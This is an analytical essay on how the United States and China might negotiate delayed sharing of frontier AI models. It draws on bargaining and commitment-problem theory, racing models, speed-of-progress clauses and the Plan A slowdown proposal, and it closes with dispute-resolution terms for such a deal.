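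But neither side can count the copies of a shared model. The Washington treaty forbade its members to give or sell warships to any other navy, and a breach would have been obvious as soon as the ship sailed under a new flag. A recipient could pass an AI model to an ally, or lose it to a thief, without anyone noticing. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for examining every export of advanced weights, saying that they "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously" and that one leak would be difficult to contain. A leader would therefore have to assume that any model it gave to one rival might eventually reach everyone, including groups outside the agreement.

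## How could rival states negotiate the length of the delay?

The agreed delay has to be shorter than the lag a rival would have without the agreement, or the rival won't concede anything for it now. China has trailed by about seven months on average, so a twelve-month delay would only insure it against falling much further behind. The delay also has to be long enough that the leader would rather sign than keep its models to itself.

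### A range between three months and seven

Suppose that without a deal, the rival would match each of the leader's models seven months later. The leader would give up part of that lead only in return for something, such as the rival abandoning a dangerous line of research. If the leader would give up as much as four months for this, it will accept any delay of at least three months. The two sides can then agree on any delay between three and seven months. With a five-month delay, the rival gets each model two months before it could have matched it, and the leader keeps two more months of lead than the minimum it would have accepted.

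The rival also loses something by restraining itself. If it counts that loss as equal to one month of lag, it will refuse any delay above six months, and the range shrinks. If it counts the loss as five months, it will refuse any delay above two months, and the leader won't accept a delay that short. A deal is possible only if the leader gains more from the restraint than the rival loses.

Even when some delay would be acceptable to both sides, they may fail to agree on one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle that war harms both sides, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. One reason they fail is that each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and can get better terms by lying about it. In talks over a delay, the rival would gain by exaggerating how close behind it is, and the leader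 by insisting that it could never accept less than six months.

A state that tells the truth about its strength may not be believed, and proving the claim may hurt it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan had no good way to convince Russia of the quality of its forces. Russia had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan. A Chinese developer with a strong unreleased model would be in a similar position. Showing the model would prove that China's lag was short, but it would also let American researchers study the model and might prompt the US government to tighten its chip controls.

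The leader therefore has to gamble. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains that a more generous offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less for the state that makes it. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival's unaided lag is seven months and a 30% chance that it is five, and ignore the cost of restraint. An offer of just under five months is sure to succeed and leaves the leader nearly two months above its limit. An offer of just under seven months would leave it nearly four months above, but has a 30% chance of failing even though a deal was available. The tougher offer still gains the leader more on average, about 2.8 months, so a leader that looks only at averages will make it.

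### When the two sides expect different speeds

Suppose both sides would accept a five-month delay at today's pace of progress, but they disagree about the future pace. The leader expects the pace to hold, so it expects a five-month delay to produce a gap of about 6 ECI points. The rival expects the pace to triple as AI takes over AI research, so it expects the same delay to produce a gap of 17.5 points, equal to fifteen months of progress at today's pace. To keep the gap at about 6 points, the rival would have to ask for a delay of about 50 days, well below the leader's minimum of three months. The talks could fail even though both sides would accept the same gap in ability.

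Two states that disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on a delay if its length depends on the speed of progress. They could set the delay at five months divided by s, where s is the speed of progress at the time divided by the speed at signing. The leader expects s to stay at 1, so it thinks the clause won't shorten the delay. The rival expects s to reach 3, so it thinks the clause will keep it from falling behind by an extra ten months of progress, measured at the signing speed. The two sides need to agree on how to measure the speed, but not on a forecast.

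Whether the leader's three-month limit can shrink as AI improves faster depends on what the limit is for. If the leader wants time to fix its software before the rival can run the model, it needs three months however fast AI is improving. If it wants to stay ahead in ability, one month would give it the same lead if AI were improving three times as fast. The table assumes the first case, which is harder because the clause can never cut the delay below three months. Both gaps are in months of progress at the pace when the two sides signed.

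| Speed compared with signing | Gap under a fixed five months | Delay under the speed clause | Gap under the speed clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 5 | 5 months | 5 |
| 1.5 times | 7.5 | 3.3 months | 5 |
| 3 times | 15 | 3 months | 9 |
| 10 times | 50 | 3 months | 30 |

The rival has more reason to support a speed clause, which would shorten the delay if progress accelerated, because under a fixed delay it would fall further behind. But the leader can better predict acceleration because it can see its own unreleased models. A leader that privately expected the pace of progress to triple would prefer a fixed five-month delay, so its refusal to sign a speed clause would be some evidence that it expected acceleration. The refusal wouldn't be proof, because the leader might also object to the testing or fear that the rival would inflate the measured speed.

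A leader that expected a slowdown would want the clause to lengthen the delay as well as shorten it. If progress ran at half the speed, the delay would be ten months. The rival would presumably demand a cap of seven months or less, since after that it could match the models by itself.

### Why the bargain may fail later

Two states can agree on everything and still be unable to rely on each other, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to stay generous, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon stresses that it may do so because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

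Powell works out how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a benefit, such as territory, in every period, and either can go to war to try to take all of it. War destroys a fraction d of the value. If one state's chance of winning will rise by Δ in the next period, and both states care enough about the future, the other will fight now whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 20% of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war. The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. If a 40-point rise came in one step, no concession would be large enough to prevent war. If it came in four steps of 10 points, each step would be below that threshold, and the declining state could make a small concession each time.

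Powell finds the same logic in coups and civil wars, so it isn't limited to wars between states. Under a fixed delay, the leader gains strength when AI progress accelerates. A rival that expects this might restart the research it gave up, steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem.

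The leader also has more reason to cheat when AI progress is faster. If the delay is five months and the rival's own research would keep it seven months behind, the leader extends its lead by two months when it stops the handovers. At the recent pace, two months of progress is 2.3 ECI points, which hardly justifies a crisis, but at ten times that pace it is 23 points. The gain is larger still if the rival has neglected its own research because it trusted the deal. The rival can resume the race, but that takes months to have any effect, and by then the leader may be too far ahead to catch.

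Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't give away some of its future strength. In his basic model, states can bargain over the sources of power as well as the disputed territory, so war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. This is encouraging for sharing AI models, because handing one over transfers a source of power. A cap on the leader's chips would also limit its future strength.

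However, Chadefaux shows that bargaining can fail if one side values the future more than the other, if a third state takes part, or if domestic politics makes concessions too costly. Weapons in the basic model are useful only for war, whereas an AI model that helps with hacking also writes software and runs businesses. A leading state that shares its model therefore shares income as well as power, and its companies will object. In one of Chadefaux's historical examples, France's prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, but Germany still declared war on France four days later.

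In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo proposed a harsher remedy, which is to remove the gains from breaking a deal. Chips built up during a slowdown would let either side race faster if it quit, perhaps with 10 or even 100 times the computing power. Under his proposal, each side could destroy the other's new data centres without a war. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's machines, or each might build near the other, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Either side would then gain less from a breach, but this would not take back any model the leader had already shared or remove better algorithms.

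### A race in which the leader shares

In a 2022 draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager study a deal that holds only because both sides could resume racing. In their model, the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery could be the breakthrough that ends the race, giving the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss.

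Under the sharing deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays a fixed number of discoveries rather than a fixed number of months. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. The laggard gives up any chance of winning but gets a growing stock of tested technology for free and faces fewer accidents. If either side cheats, both race from then on.

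A deal is sometimes easiest when the laggard is far behind, because a laggard with no hope of winning may stop racing anyway. But when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough, the laggard always has a reason to do research, and a deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader has to be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather stop sharing because it will probably win anyway.

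That example assumes that losing the race is very harmful. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm to a quarter of its original level, the leader refused to share at any gap because it no longer feared a race enough. So higher stakes can make a deal easier by giving the leader a stronger reason to keep its rival out of the race.

If AI progress speeds up, a fixed delay can leave the rival further behind and also remove the leader's incentive to honour it. If five months of progress amounts to two discoveries at signing, it amounts to six once the rate of progress triples. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader would have stopped sharing long before the gap reached six discoveries.

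Stafford and Trager also test handovers at regular intervals, for cases where the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. But discoveries are partly luck. Suppose the leader has a 25% chance of a discovery in each period and hands one over every four periods, which matches its average output. In any four periods, there is a 32% chance that it discovers nothing and a 26% chance that it makes two or more discoveries. A leader that began two discoveries ahead would have nothing left to share if it discovered nothing for three four-period stretches in a row. The chance of this happening in the first three stretches is only 3%, but if it did, the laggard couldn't tell the bad luck from cheating, and the deal would collapse.

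States would still keep to some regular schedules, as long as discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare and the final breakthrough is probably a long way off. The model assumes that the chance of a discovery never changes, so it leaves out acceleration. It also assumes that the laggard completely stops its research on the relevant technology, which China is very unlikely to do. The model's most useful lesson is probably that states will have less reason to keep their promises if they wait to negotiate until automated AI research is close, because they will have less future cooperation to lose.

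### How much of a lead should the leader keep?

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies should extend their lead over China in AI, and that they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models. Anthropic fears what the Chinese government would do with the best models, including automated repression and hacking. It also argues that a close race is dangerous in itself, because companies would rush releases and governments would be reluctant to regulate. It believes talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

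A larger American lead would change the terms. If China's unaided lag grew from seven months to eighteen, sharing models after twelve months would give China models it could not yet build, and the United States could ask for more in return. But a leader that far ahead might see no reason to offer anything, as in Stafford and Trager's model. A lead of 12 to 24 months is 14 to 28 ECI points at the recent pace and 42 to 84 at triple that pace. Anthropic expects AI to speed up the development of new models. It also wants to restrict the supply of chips to Chinese developers, a policy in which it has a commercial interest because it competes with them.

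Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown, several companies in several countries would reach comparable capability, and no single project would build up an overwhelming lead. The goals include preventing a few chief executives or a single president from controlling all of the most capable AI, and avoiding a war caused by a sudden shift in the balance of power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

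*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026, written with Simon Goldstein) is closer to Plan A on what China would accept. It argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both sides. A believable threat would lengthen the lag that China expects without a deal, which would make a given delay more attractive to China. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) had already argued that China's progress made collaboration the rational American response.

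If they are right about second place, a fixed delay with no end date has a serious flaw, because a rival that depends on handovers stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. The two sides could instead cut the delay by a month each year, so that a five-month delay reached zero after five years. But after two years the delay would reach three months, the shortest the leader would accept, and the leader would need a new reason to go further. Alternatively, the agreement could leave the rival free to overtake the leader through its own research. The rival would then not be kept permanently in second place, but the leader would get less restraint from it in return for its models.

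Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any terms would suit both sides. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. If so, there may be no length of delay that both would accept, because the two governments care more about who ends up ahead than about the number of months.

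China's worry about containment is already public. In September, the two governments said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants the talks only to show each side what the other fears and how it is responding, and to stay separate from economic competition. That limited goal is probably easier to achieve than a sharing schedule, which would almost certainly get tied up with chip exports.

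American policy on chip exports to China is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of chip controls, with a middle course more likely than either. Until the US government chooses, neither side can be confident about the length of the unaided lag, and the delay must be shorter than that lag.

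### Is Plan A really a deal?

According to the critique of *AI 2040* mentioned earlier, Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. The omission is serious because each government would have the power to cripple the other's AI industry. It would also be hard to fix, because any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither power would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

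Kokotajlo replied that governments could handle each dispute as it came up and still be better off than they are now. The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for the definite danger of a rival controlling the switch. China might gain from using the switch if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

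The critic also doubts that China would see any need for the deal. Plan A assumes that China will fear being left behind, but the critic puts the American lead at only about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. China leads in many other industries, including batteries, electric cars and industrial robots. Even if eight months were enough for the United States to dominate, Chinese leaders might not believe it in time.

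Kokotajlo conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side that is falling behind usually does. The critic accepted this point. It is consistent with the bargaining range, where a shorter unaided lag gives the rival less to gain and the leader a smaller lead to protect. Even so, the two governments may not want a deal at the same time.

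### The terms to settle

The starting length depends on the unaided lag, which nobody can measure exactly. If the true lag is four months instead of seven, the range runs only from three to four months, and an offer of five is useless. The two sides could start at seven months, when a handover gives away very little, and move to five after the first few transfers go smoothly.

Reviews should probably be monthly, since quarterly ones could miss much of an acceleration in progress. But a review shouldn't renegotiate the whole agreement. If progress is accelerating, the leading state will be stronger at each review and could use that strength to demand better terms. It is safer for the reviewers to apply a formula from the original agreement and change nothing else unless both sides consent.

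Somebody also has to judge the speed of progress. A panel with equal numbers from each side could deadlock, and the critic's point about deciding votes applies to a neutral chair as well. The two governments might accept a chair with very little discretion, who would have to pick whichever side's estimate of the speed was closer to the test results. An exaggerated estimate would then be likely to lose, whereas if the chair could average the two estimates, the rival would gain by claiming that progress had sped up sixfold when it had sped up only threefold.

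It might be wiser for the judges to announce only the new delay and keep the detailed scores confidential. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities can lower the risk of disaster if the states turn out to be far apart, but raise it if they turn out to be close together. States in a close race have more reason to cut corners on safety. However, keeping the scores confidential would give the rival less evidence that the result was fair.

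The agreement also needs a rule for what happens during a dispute, so that neither side gains by refusing to settle. The rule could penalize both sides, for example by cutting the delay to three months and making the rival suspend its largest training runs until the dispute ends. The leader could still refuse to deliver its models. A technical guarantee, such as encrypted weights that a third party can unlock on the due date, might cover models the leader has already deposited, but not those it has yet to train.
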